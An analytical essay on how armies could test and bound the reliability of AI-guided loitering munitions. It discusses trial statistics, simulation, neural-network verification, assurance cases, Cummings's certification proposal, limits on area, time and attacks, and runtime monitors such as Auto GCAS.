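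Human errors can also have shared causes. Most of the people in the control room of the Vincennes accepted the same wrong identification, and a bad order can mislead a whole brigade. But an army's pilots are unlikely to all start mistaking the same lorry for a tank overnight, whereas one software update can introduce that error in every munition that receives it. An update can also correct every copy at once, while retraining thousands of pilots takes months.

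One response is to begin with a few launches and add more as evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on releasing self-driving cars in stages like this, which limits the risk while there is still little evidence. With munitions, this would work only if someone checked what each one had hit before the next group was launched. A cap on the number of attacks would limit the damage from undetected faults.

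### What failure rate would be tolerable

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that the airliner standard is the wrong one, because armies have never required it of their weapons. Armies still use artillery, although 3.6 per cent of the missions in Goldsmith's records landed on friendly forces. An army would need only 82 failure-free sorties to show that its autonomous munition has a lower failure rate than that.

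The law does not obviously require a particular level of reliability. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics who call autonomous weapons unreliable misunderstand the principle of distinction, which forbids directing attacks at civilians and attacking indiscriminately. Neither prohibition sets a maximum error rate. *Measuring Reliability*, a guidance card on AI ethics for UK defence, calls for thresholds that balance operational needs against the consequences of failure.

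This reply seems right about airliners. An army that demanded one failure in a billion would never field the munition, and might instead use artillery that does more harm. But a failure rate isn't acceptable for a new weapon just because armies have tolerated it before, and Goldsmith's figure leaves out civilians. Strigini mentions a RAND argument for adopting self-driving cars early so that roads become safer sooner, and asks whether it is fair to shift risk between present and future users. With weapons, much of the risk falls on civilians who never agreed to it.

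The tolerable failure rate also depends on how much harm the failures cause. Pan and colleagues measure risk roughly as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. A munition that mistakes empty sheds for tanks once in 100 sorties may be more acceptable than one that hits a full bus once in 1,000.

Finally, the number of trials needed depends on how often the army uses the weapon. A failure rate of 3.6 per cent means about four false engagements in a raid with 100 munitions, but 360 in a campaign with 10,000. Commanders could therefore set the maximum failure rate by dividing the number of false engagements they would accept by the number of munitions they expect to launch. If they would accept an average of one false engagement in the whole campaign, the failure probability can be at most one in 10,000. Showing that by testing alone would take 29,956 trials without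 a failure, about three times the number of munitions in the campaign.

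## What proofs, simulation and assurance cases add to trials

An army that cannot fly 29,956 sorties can gather other evidence about its munition. Engineers can simulate the munition, prove facts about its software, have testers try to fool it, and work out how an operation could go wrong even if every part works. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends all of these methods and warns that none provides enough evidence alone. Each can replace some trials, but only under assumptions, most of which concern how closely the test conditions match those of war.

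### Simulation

A simulator feeds artificial camera images to the munition's real software and lets it fly through a modelled landscape. Its main advantage is that, if it runs faster than real time, it can cover far more conditions than a test range. Weather, terrain, traffic, enemy tactics and friendly forces can combine into billions or trillions of conditions, according to the guidebook. A program can vary the light, terrain and sensor noise automatically, and can include scenes too dangerous to stage.

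Simulated sorties are good evidence about real ones only if the simulator includes whatever makes the munition fail. As a formula, with q for the share of real sorties that involve something the simulator leaves out:

Real failure rate = (1 − q) × simulated failure rate + q × failure rate in the situations left out

If the munition completes a million simulated sorties without a false engagement, that supports a false-engagement rate in simulation below about three in a million. But suppose 1 per cent of real sorties involve something the simulator lacks, such as hot air shimmering over a road, and the munition attacks wrongly in a tenth of those. Its real false-engagement rate is then about one in 1,000, and another billion sorties in the same simulator would not reveal this.

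Engineers call the mismatch the "reality gap". They can measure part of it by flying the same sorties on a range and comparing the results, but only for situations the range can stage. According to the guidebook, methods that cover many circumstances generally have to simplify them, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover many. Simulation is therefore better at finding faults, and at choosing which sorties to fly for real, than at showing that no faults remain.

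### Proofs about ordinary software

A test checks one input, whereas a proof covers every input in a specified set. Engineers can often get such proofs for conventional code. In model checking, they build a finite model of the program and a computer examines every state the model can reach. In theorem proving, they construct a mathematical proof that the design meets its specification.

The munition's attack rule is a good candidate for proof. Engineers could prove that the software never gives the attack command if the reported position is outside the square or the thirty minutes have run out, and they could not establish this as firmly with any number of test sorties.

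But the proof applies to the reported position, which jamming can make wrong. A proof also cannot show that the engineers wrote down the right rule.

### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can ask the same kind of question about a recognition network. A verifier searches a specified set of inputs for one that breaks a rule, and if it can show that there is none, it has proved the rule. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) identifies local robustness as the property that researchers study most. In its simplest form:

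For every picture x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in any pixel, f(x) = f(x₀)

Here x₀ is a picture that the network labels correctly, and f(x) is the label it gives to x. For the munition, engineers might take one picture of a bus and prove that no slight change in its brightness would make the network label it a tank.

Such a proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but they would all look nearly identical to a person. A colour image of 56 by 56 pixels contains 9,408 values, and if each can move up or down by as many as two brightness levels, there are about 10^6,576 possible images. The proof rules out an attack that relies on invisible changes to this one picture, but it does not cover the same bus when it is muddy or seen from another angle. Engineers cannot specify "every picture of a bus" in terms of pixels. If they could, they could use that specification to recognise buses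 and would hardly need a network. A network could be provably robust to invisible changes in every picture in its training set and still do as badly in new places as Shaya's did.

Size also limits what verifiers can prove. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual competition that compares the best verifiers. One of its networks, for avoiding aircraft collisions, has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The competition set only 18 problems on that classifier, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each. A single colour frame from a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel camera has about 6.2 million values, roughly 40 times the classifier's number of inputs.

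Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification "an open problem". *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports that existing verifiers can handle only networks far smaller than any modern foundation model, such as a large language model. These verifiers therefore cannot provide proofs for the agents that might plan the munition's mission.

Verification tools may improve quickly. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to write, in two months, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition. Faster verifiers will allow proofs about larger networks, but engineers will still have to work out how to specify what counts as a bus.

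Many proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Real chips round their results, so a picture very close to the boundary between "bus" and "tank" might get different labels on different hardware.

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) points out that most of this work examines the network alone. Studies of whole systems with cameras have mainly covered runway landing and lane tracking, using simplified models of the camera or the network. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a newer approach that combines proofs with statistics. Roughly, engineers use trials to find a bound that the recognition errors rarely exceed, then prove that the rest of the system is safe while the errors stay within that bound. This approach again assumes that the trials resemble the war.

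### Adversarial testing

In an adversarial test, a team looks for situations that make the system fail. This suits weapons, because an enemy will do the same. The munition's fault with tarpaulin-covered lorries shows up in one sortie in 1,000, so random trials would take 1,000 sorties on average to find it. A team that suspected covers were a problem might try fifty of them on the first day.

The team can prove that a weakness exists by finding one, but if it fails, the army learns only that these people did not find one with the time and ideas they had. The army also cannot estimate a failure rate from the results, because the team chose the situations for their difficulty.

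### Hazard analysis

Some accidents happen although no part has failed. For these, the guidebook recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the operation. They then ask how each command could be dangerous:

- if the system does not give it
- if the system gives it
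- if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- if it lasts too long or stops too soon.

When analysts ask these questions about the munition's attack command, they find cases such as failing to attack a tank that is firing on troops, attacking a bus, or attacking a tank five seconds after an ambulance has stopped beside it. Finally, they look for the causes of each case.

The guidebook cites a 2023 study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Experts carried out an STPA after the mandatory safety reviews but before the test flights. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for passing control between the person and the software, and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The study is good evidence that ordinary reviews miss a lot, but it does not show how much the experts missed, and STPA does not produce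 probabilities.

### An assurance case for the munition

An assurance case combines these different kinds of evidence in one argument. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. It should also list "defeaters", which are reasons that a claim might be false. Suppose the claim is that, over a particular square of open desert, fewer than one sortie in 1,000 will end in a false engagement. The case might look like this:

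| Step in the argument | Main evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The munition attacks only inside the square and within 30 minutes | Proof of the attack rule; flights under jamming | The enemy feeds it a false position |
| Fewer than one sortie in 1,000 fails on the range | 2,995 failure-free sorties; adversarial tests | The sorties were not independent |
| **The square resembles the range (weakest step)** | Reconnaissance; a commander's judgement | Unfamiliar vehicles, new decoys |
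| The munition carries the version that testers approved | A digital signature on the software | Engineers retrained it last week |
| The commander's assessment of civilian risk stays valid | Recent surveillance; a short mission | A bus arrives after launch |

The argument fails if any step fails. If the army is 99 per cent sure of four steps and 70 per cent sure of the fifth, it cannot be more than 70 per cent sure that all five hold. If its doubts about the steps are independent, the figure is about 67 per cent, and making the four strong steps certain would raise it only to 70 per cent.

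The weakest step is the claim that the square resembles the range, because the enemy partly controls how alike they are. Someone also has to know which differences matter. Shaya's network relied on the ground around the vehicles, which an officer comparing two stretches of desert might not think to check.

The army could improve this step by flying the munition's camera over the square without permission to attack, and having analysts check its labels. That would provide real evidence about the local traffic, if the army had time and could get an aircraft there, but the enemy could still bring in new decoys the next day.

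### What American test guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, and it must include examples unlike the training data. This guards against software that does well only on familiar pictures. Simulations, which must go through the department's accreditation process, complement live tests instead of replacing them. Live-fire testing must include attempts to corrupt the system's data ("poisoning"), deceive it ("evasion") and extract information from it.

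The manual also requires programmes to plan how, once a weapon is in service, they will detect changes in the system or its surroundings that may require new tests. But it sets no maximum failure rate. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, so it offers no procedure for approving a language-model agent that directs munitions. The department says it will add both kinds of AI when test procedures for them mature.

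The 2025 guidebook gives advice for earlier stages of development. It warns that testers may be unable to evaluate the pattern that a "black box" such as a neural network has learned. For example, a vehicle might appear to recognise stop signs but actually stop for a certain shade of red. Testers who showed it only ordinary stop signs would not notice, so performance in untested situations remains unknown.

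Repeating one set of conditions does little to solve this, so the guidebook calls for trials across the range of conditions a system may meet. Twenty factors with three settings each give about 3.5 billion combinations. With combinatorial testing, which the manual mentions, testers can cover every pair of settings at least once in only a few dozen tests. These tests would probably expose a fault that occurs only when there is both dusk and dust, but they might miss one that also requires a lorry carrying a long pole.

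The guidebook also suggests certifying a system for one task at a time, much as trainees qualify in stages. The munition might first be certified for tanks in open desert by day, and later for farmland if the evidence supported it. This fits Wood's argument that reliability is specific to a particular use. But armies find new uses for their weapons. The guidebook notes that the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, was meant for fixed targets such as buildings until crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. A learned system put to a new use in this way would be operating outside its certificate.

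The guidebook recommends tracking progress by plotting failures over time and fitting a growth curve. One common curve puts the total number of failures after n sorties at a × n^b, with b below 1 for a system that is improving. Suppose the munition makes 20 wrong decisions in its first 100 sorties and 63 in its first 1,000. That fits a total of 2√n and a failure rate of 1/√n, which is about 3 per cent after 1,000 sorties. If the trend continued, the rate would fall to one in 1,000 after a million sorties. Such a curve can show that a programme is far from its goal, but it is weaker evidence that the goal has been met, because the trend may not continue. The guidebook adds that most such models ignore changes in the environment.

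The guidebook recommends using human performance as a baseline but warns that suitable standards may not exist. The tools for making this comparison were still in development when the guidebook was published.

### Cummings's case for certification

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and one of the U.S. Navy's first female fighter pilots, thinks we should rely more on testing, and less on human control, than others propose. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argues that people who control an attack at the last moment often do it badly. In 1994, for example, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

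Cummings thinks human control is most meaningful before an attack, when people decide what to attack and under which conditions. She would therefore replace "meaningful human control" of each attack with "meaningful human certification" at two levels. Senior commanders would certify that a target is legitimate. Manufacturers and armed forces would certify, to strict international standards, that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. She would also remove American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. She thinks armies would be obliged to use a weapon that proved better than people.

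Her example of success is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which can fly over 1,000 miles to a well-mapped building and strike within metres of its aim point. But people choose the building, so the Tomahawk is not an autonomous weapon under the American directive. Its record is evidence that guidance can be trusted, but it is little evidence that a machine can be trusted to choose targets. Certifying the weapon also would not prevent people from choosing the wrong target. In 1999, an American aircraft dropped a working bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had supplied the wrong coordinates.

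Cummings wrote in 2019 that computer vision for moving targets did not meet her standard and that engineers "do not know how to test these systems for possible errors". Her proposal therefore relied on a test that nobody had invented. Certification would still keep a weapon that cannot pass out of service, but it would require evidence without providing a way to get it.

### Learning from self-driving cars

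Cummings returned to testing in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), where she classified crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023. In about 50 per cent, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, possibly because it had braked for an obstacle that did not exist. In 33 per cent, other people did something unexpected. The car missed an object in 10 per cent and planned badly in 7 per cent.

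Cummings says developers had anticipated only the missed objects and bad plans, and learned about the problems behind the other 83 per cent once the cars were on real roads. She concludes that no AI system that learns from data can be ready for use after simulation alone. She wants countries to pay for physical test ranges, develop common test protocols and share what they learn.

The percentages are shares of crashes, so they have the same weakness as friendly-fire shares. If a car rarely hits anything, a high proportion of its crashes will be ones in which someone hits it. The percentages are still a useful warning about tests that cover only the failures engineers can imagine.

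It is less clear that a test range would have revealed the same problems. Cummings suggests that shadows and low sun may cause some of the false detections, and a range has both. But the people on a range are mostly staff following a plan, so they rarely do anything unexpected. Self-driving cars did encounter unexpected actions in San Francisco, but they also crashed with members of the public, and finding a weapon's faults in the same way would mean killing people.

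Cummings also judges generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons. Much of her evidence concerns GPT-4-era models, and newer models have made some of it outdated, including her claim that such systems cannot reliably do mathematics. The case against using generative AI in weapons now rests more on its inconsistency than on a lack of ability.

A more basic objection to both proposals is that a certificate is valid only for the conditions it was based on. Cummings could reply that commanders would certify the conditions as well as the target. They would then have to decide whether today's square falls within the certificate, which is the weakest step in the munition's assurance case. A pilot's licence also covers situations the examiner never saw, but examiners have long experience of how pilots cope with new situations, and nobody has comparable experience with newly trained networks.

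### Whether layered evidence can justify use

Supporters of layered evidence accept that each method has gaps but argue that the other methods fill them. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence judged in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons "have been and can continue to be used" lawfully if a human commander or operator authorises their use. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) takes a similar view of testing and recommends shared simulation tools, measurable standards and contracts that require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI.

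The reasoning behind this is sound. A munition that fails once in 100 sorties has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. If an adversarial team would also miss its fault one time in five, and the two tests were independent, the munition would pass both only 1 per cent of the time. But both tests may miss the same fault. If neither the range staff nor the adversarial team thought to include combine harvesters, for example, the chance of passing both might stay near 5 per cent. The commission's appeal to experience has a similar problem, because most existing autonomous weapons follow simple rules and attack easily recognised objects.

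Critics argue that this kind of confidence cannot be justified for opaque systems that keep changing. Testers cannot predict which situations will make a network fail, so they cannot know what their evidence leaves out. Critics add that each retraining creates a new system with a shorter record. The Department of Defense's own guidebook supports parts of this argument, saying that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that the results for a system that learns in use are only a "snapshot".

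The complaint that neural networks are opaque seems weaker than the complaint that they change. An opaque network that engineers leave unchanged can build up a record, as Wood's combat dogs do, and in an empty desert or over open sea a commander can check most of what matters about the surroundings. But an army loses much of its evidence if it keeps retraining its software, and if it stops, the enemy has time to find a disguise that works.

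Some of this disagreement is about facts that armies could collect, and the most useful would be a record of how well testers predict failure rates. Before moving a trial to a new place, testers would write down the failure rate they expected, with a margin of error, and then measure the actual rate. Layered evidence would deserve much more trust if the measured rate fell within that margin in nine out of ten new places. If a system predicted to fail 1 per cent of the time regularly failed 20 per cent of the time, the sceptics would be right about that kind of system.

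Armies could also count how many of a weapon's failures after fielding are of a type listed in its assurance case. They could run every new version through the same hidden test data and publish how often an update makes something worse. They could also measure how long a fresh adversarial team needs to find a disguise that fools the weapon. If the team needs two days and retraining takes a week, the weapon will spend most of the war with a known weakness.

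## Limiting the targets, area, time and number of attacks

An army that does not know how often its munition will make mistakes can still limit the harm they do through bounded action, which means restricting the munition's targets, area, time and number of attacks. A commander can then work out a worst case without knowing the error rate, which is hard to establish for a new place through trials, simulations or proofs, although the limits do not make the recognition software more accurate.

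### Expected harm and maximum harm

The harm a commander should expect from a raid depends on the error rate, but the most harm the raid could do does not:

Expected harm = attacks × probability of error × average harm per error

Harm cap = weapons released × greatest harm per weapon

Suppose, with invented figures, that a commander sends 20 loitering munitions over the square, and that each can attack only once because it destroys itself. A false engagement kills four civilians on average, but could kill 50 if the munition hits a full bus. If one attack in 1,000 is a false engagement, the expected harm is 20 × 0.001 × 4, or 0.08 deaths. If local traffic confuses the software and one attack in five is a false engagement, the expected harm is 16 deaths. In both cases the cap is 20 × 50, or 1,000 deaths.

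The cap is useful because the commander controls it. Launching five munitions instead of 20 lowers it from 1,000 deaths to 250, and also using a smaller warhead that could kill at most ten people on a bus lowers it to 50. The cap is a poor forecast, though, since 1,000 deaths is far more than anyone would expect.

Experts' estimates of rare failures can differ by a factor of 1,000. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) recalls in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at roughly one in 100, while its managers put it at one in 100,000. For the raid, with the same cap, the expected harm would be 0.8 deaths at the engineers' figure and 0.0008 at the managers'. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions after the first, so the engineers were probably closer.

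"Greatest harm per weapon" is also an estimate, because a small warhead that hits a fuel lorry can do more damage than the warhead alone. Scharre also worries that autonomous weapons on patrol during a crisis could attack a real enemy target and start a war that nobody intended. Capping the number of warheads does not limit that harm. A cap is therefore most useful in a war that has already begun, and away from cities.

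### Damage before people regain control

Scharre uses "damage potential" for the harm a faulty weapon could do before someone corrects it. It depends on the warhead, the type of target, the weapon's reach, how much ammunition it carries, how fast it attacks and how long people take to intervene. The last three combine roughly like this:

Wrong attacks = the smaller of (weapons on board) and (attacks per minute × minutes until someone stops it)

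A drone that carries six missiles and fires one every two minutes will make two or three wrong attacks if its supervisor needs five minutes to notice the error and stop it. If the radio link is down, the drone may make six.

To show how much this matters, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars: the HARM missile, the Harpy loitering munition and two hypothetical drones. All four could use the same sensor and targeting software, so they could misidentify a friendly or civilian radar equally often.

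| Weapon | Who picks the radar | Wrong attacks before someone can step in | Where they could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Operator | One | Near the intended radar, within about 4.5 minutes |
| Harpy | Weapon | One | Over a wide area, for more than 2.5 hours |
| Drone that asks for approval | Operator | One | Near the approved target |
| Fully autonomous drone | Weapon | As many as it has missiles | Potentially thousands of miles, for 8 to 24 hours |

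Scharre argues that armies should add up the potential damage from all weapons of one type operating at once, because every copy may share the same fault. Twenty Harpies in the air could make at most 20 wrong attacks, and the operator may have no way to recall them. A limit on each weapon therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the number in flight.

### Target type

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to write limits of this kind into a treaty. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) recommends limits on the type of target, the duration and area of operation, the number of engagements and the presence of civilians, together with human supervision. It gives no figures for area, duration or number. It also proposes banning weapons that target people and weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.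 It lists weapons that use machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable, so the second ban might rule out the loitering munition however tight its limits were.

For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude a hotel where troops are sleeping or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, which can be lawful targets, but only while those circumstances last. The ICRC gives the example of utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A weapon that looks for those trucks may also attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

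The limit on target types depends on the AI more than the other limits do. Restricting a weapon to armoured vehicles does not stop it from attacking a tractor if its software labels the tractor as an armoured vehicle. A simple sensor can help. For example, a munition that homes on radar signals will not attack a bus, because a bus does not emit any. But a munition that measured only weight or heat might not reliably distinguish a loaded lorry from a light armoured vehicle. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, concludes that technical target profiles are not enough by themselves, because a person or object can gain legal protection without any change that a sensor would detect.

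### Area and duration

A smaller search area exposes fewer civilians, but it makes the software's nominations more accurate only if the commander has some idea of where the tanks are. In the earlier example, the 10 km square contained 1,000 objects, of which 20 were tanks, and about 49 per cent of the nominations were correct. Suppose scouts report that all 20 tanks are in a 2 km square in one corner. If the other objects are spread evenly, about 39 of them are in that smaller square. The same software would nominate 19 tanks and, on average, 0.8 other objects, so 96 per cent of its nominations would be correct. If the commander shrinks the search area without such a report, the numbers of tanks and other objects fall in the same proportion, and about 49 per cent of nominations are still correct.

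Time limits matter because people and vehicles can enter the area during the search. A bus travelling at 40 km/h can cover 20 km in a thirty-minute search, so any bus within 20 km of the square could reach it before the search ends. To know in advance which vehicles the munition might meet, the commander would need to survey about 2,160 square kilometres. Cutting the search to five minutes reduces that to about 270 square kilometres, and also cutting the square to the 2 km corner reduces it to about 66. A few reconnaissance drones could survey 66 square kilometres, but probably not 2,160.

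The law, as well as prudence, calls for these limits. In the ICRC's view, the user has to judge, when activating the weapon, whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. The user can do this only if the limits leave few possible outcomes. Boulanin and colleagues add that weapons that operate for long periods need tighter restrictions on everything else.

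Designers can build some of these limits into the hardware, so that software does not have to enforce them. A weapon bolted to a ship's deck stays with the ship, and a munition with ten minutes of fuel cannot search for longer than that.

### Number of attacks

A loitering munition that destroys itself when it attacks can attack only once, whatever its software does. For a weapon with many warheads, someone has to set a limit on the number of attacks. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions offers a precedent. It bans most weapons that scatter explosive submunitions but exempts those with fewer than ten, provided, among other conditions, that each submunition seeks a single target object and can destroy or deactivate itself electronically.

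A cap on the number of munitions launched at once limits the damage from a fault that every copy shares. In the earlier campaign of 100 launches a day, an army could discover such a fault after 20 attacks if it launched in groups of 20 and checked what each group hit before sending the next. This would take only five checks a day, but each check needs video or an inspection of the wreckage, and both may be unavailable behind enemy lines.

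Stock exchanges have a similar safeguard. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped cut the Dow Jones index by nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* recounts that regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices plunge, and it proposes human circuit breakers for weapons. A launch cap provides some of the same protection without requiring anyone to notice a fault within seconds.

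### Places without civilians

If no civilians are in the area, a false engagement cannot kill one, though it can still kill friendly troops or enemies who are surrendering. According to the ICRC, armies already use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Boulanin and colleagues explain that a military can declare and enforce an exclusion zone at sea or in the air. On land it can use fences, warning signs and recorded voices. Programmers can also mark schools and hospitals on the weapon's map as places it must not strike.

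Landmines show the risk of relying on such measures. In 1996, states agreed on rules that included fencing and monitoring minefields and limiting how long mines stay active. A year later, most states decided that these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them. A fence protects civilians only while someone maintains it and the people nearby respect it, and both become less likely as a war goes on.

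Boulanin and colleagues say armies should combine limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings and human supervision. If one becomes weaker, the others have to become stricter. For instance, an enemy who jams the radio link makes supervision impossible, so an army that expects jamming needs tighter limits on targets, area and time.

### Schraagen's "bounded autonomy"

The human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that limits like these make human control of autonomous weapons possible. He draws on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "bounded rationality", which holds that people choose sensibly only within a simplified picture of the world. Schraagen argues that machines similarly act on their own only within the simplified picture people give them.

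Schraagen separates platform autonomy, the weapon's ability to select and attack targets, from mission autonomy, which covers the task and the constraints that people set beforehand. For the loitering munition, choosing one tank over another is platform autonomy. Mission autonomy includes the square, the thirty minutes, the list of vehicle types, and the legal and ethical judgements behind them. Hundreds of people may contribute to these decisions. On this view, whether people have set and enforced the right constraints matters more than the moment when the weapon picks a target.

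Schraagen also concludes that loitering munitions are not different in kind from guided missiles, because people program the target criteria for both. But Scharre's comparison suggests that the difference is large, even if it is only one of degree. The Harpy can search for more than 30 times as long as the HARM can fly, over a much wider area, so the person who launches it knows far less about what it might hit.

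The philosopher Linda Eggert objects that control before activation does not remove the need for control afterwards. A person may program a weapon to attack enemy fighters, but the machine later chooses which individual to attack, perhaps for reasons nobody understands. Schraagen replies that a weapon that departs from its constraints has not been properly tested, and that commanders would not accept it. This reply relies heavily on testing, but a weapon that mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a tank could easily pass a trial. The reply is more convincing for constraints that a separate device can enforce during flight.

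### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a simple, separately checked program that watches a complex controller and takes over when the controller is about to break a limit. The arrangement has four parts:

- The complex controller is the software that flies the munition and recognises targets, which nobody can fully verify.
- The checker compares a few measurements, such as position and time, with the limits.
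- The backup action is something simple and safe, such as turning back towards the centre of the square or holding fire.
- The switching rule determines when the backup action replaces the controller's commands.

The rule has to act before the munition reaches the edge of the square, because turning takes time:

Switch when distance to the edge ≤ speed × delay + turning radius + position error

At 100 km/h, the munition covers 28 metres during a one-second delay. If it banks at 45 degrees, its turning radius is about 79 metres. With a possible position error of 50 metres, the monitor should begin the turn about 160 metres from the edge.

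An attack needs a larger margin because the target can move during the final approach. A vehicle moving at 40 km/h travels 200 metres in the 18 seconds that a 500-metre approach takes. The monitor therefore has to block attacks on moving vehicles within 200 metres of the edge, and any attack that would begin in the last 18 seconds of the half hour. The monitor also needs its own control over the circuit that arms the warhead, because otherwise the complex software could bypass it.

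Engineers can prove that a checker this simple follows its rules. They can then retrain the recognition software every week without invalidating the evidence that the munition stays inside the square.

### Ground-collision avoidance and the X-62A

The U.S. Air Force has relied on a system of this kind since 2014, although the complex controller it monitors is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents fighter jets from flying into the ground while their pilots are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

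According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system combines the jet's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain to continually predict whether the jet is about to hit the ground. If so, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override it. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. One of the pilots was a student who blacked out in a hard turn and regained consciousness as the jet was recovering. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an F-22 that was reportedly upside down when the system took over, and about 2,600 feet above the ground by the end of the recovery.

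*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths of this kind, which would be about 74 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force was still maintaining the system on F-16s in March 2026 (U.S. Air Force, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026).

This is impressive evidence that a simple monitor can correct a controller that nobody can verify. But the task suits a monitor unusually well, because the ground stays where the map shows it, hitting it is always wrong, and pulling up is almost always safe. Even so, development took nearly three decades. The edge of a munition's search area is a similar limit because it is a line on a map, but the difference between a civilian and a soldier cannot be drawn on a map.

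AI software has flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board who could switch the AI off. According to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research agency, the software flew 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. That September, it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots did not need to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

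Twenty-one flights show little about reliability. Even if none had needed an intervention, they would support only a claim that fewer than 13 per cent of flights would need one. More usefully, they show that a trusted safeguard lets engineers experiment. The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, which would have been reckless without someone ready to take over. The tests also involved no live weapons, so they provide evidence about flying but not about choosing targets.

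### What a monitor cannot check

A monitor needs something it can measure and a threshold to compare it with. Some limits provide both, and others do not:

| Limit | What the monitor can use | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | A counter, or a single warhead | Very little |
| Duration | A clock on board | A clock that takes its time from false satellite signals |
| Area | Estimated position | Jamming, false signals, a wrong map |
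| Target type | The AI's own label, or a simple sensor | Decoys, unfamiliar vehicles |
| No civilians present | Usually nothing on board | Anyone who arrives after launch |

Judging whether a person is a lawful target is harder still. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell the weapons keeps legal protection from attack, but one who wants to help the enemy loses it for as long as the theft lasts. The two thefts could look identical on camera. States even disagree about what a white flag means. Some, including France and Belgium, treat it as a sign of surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk.

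Engineers could add a second neural network that looks for civilians and blocks attacks near them. This might prevent some mistakes, but the second network could fail on the same images as the first, so it could not provide the same kind of guarantee as a clock or a counter.

A munition can therefore obey all its limits and still attack a tank whose crew is surrendering beside it. The cap ensures that only one munition hits the crew, but it does not prevent that strike. This is one reason the ICRC wants to ban weapons that target people instead of just limiting them. Boulanin and colleagues similarly conclude that limits on the weapon and its surroundings are unlikely to be enough for such weapons, and that a person would probably have to supervise or approve their attacks in all circumstances.

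### When the munition does not know where it is

An area limit is only as reliable as the munition's navigation. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database, according to AFRL. A munition's monitor may also rely on satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or fake. If the monitor and the flight software share a receiver, a false signal will give both the wrong position.

A munition can also estimate its position from its own motion sensors, which an enemy cannot jam, but the error grows with time. If it grows by 1.8 km per hour, the munition could be 900 metres from its estimated position after thirty minutes. To be sure of staying inside the 10 km square, it would have to avoid the outer 900 metres, which leaves 67 per cent of the area. The same margin would leave only 1 per cent of the 2 km corner. A five-minute search would limit the error to 150 metres and leave 72 per cent of the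 corner usable. Without satellite signals, a small area is therefore practical only with a short search or better sensors.

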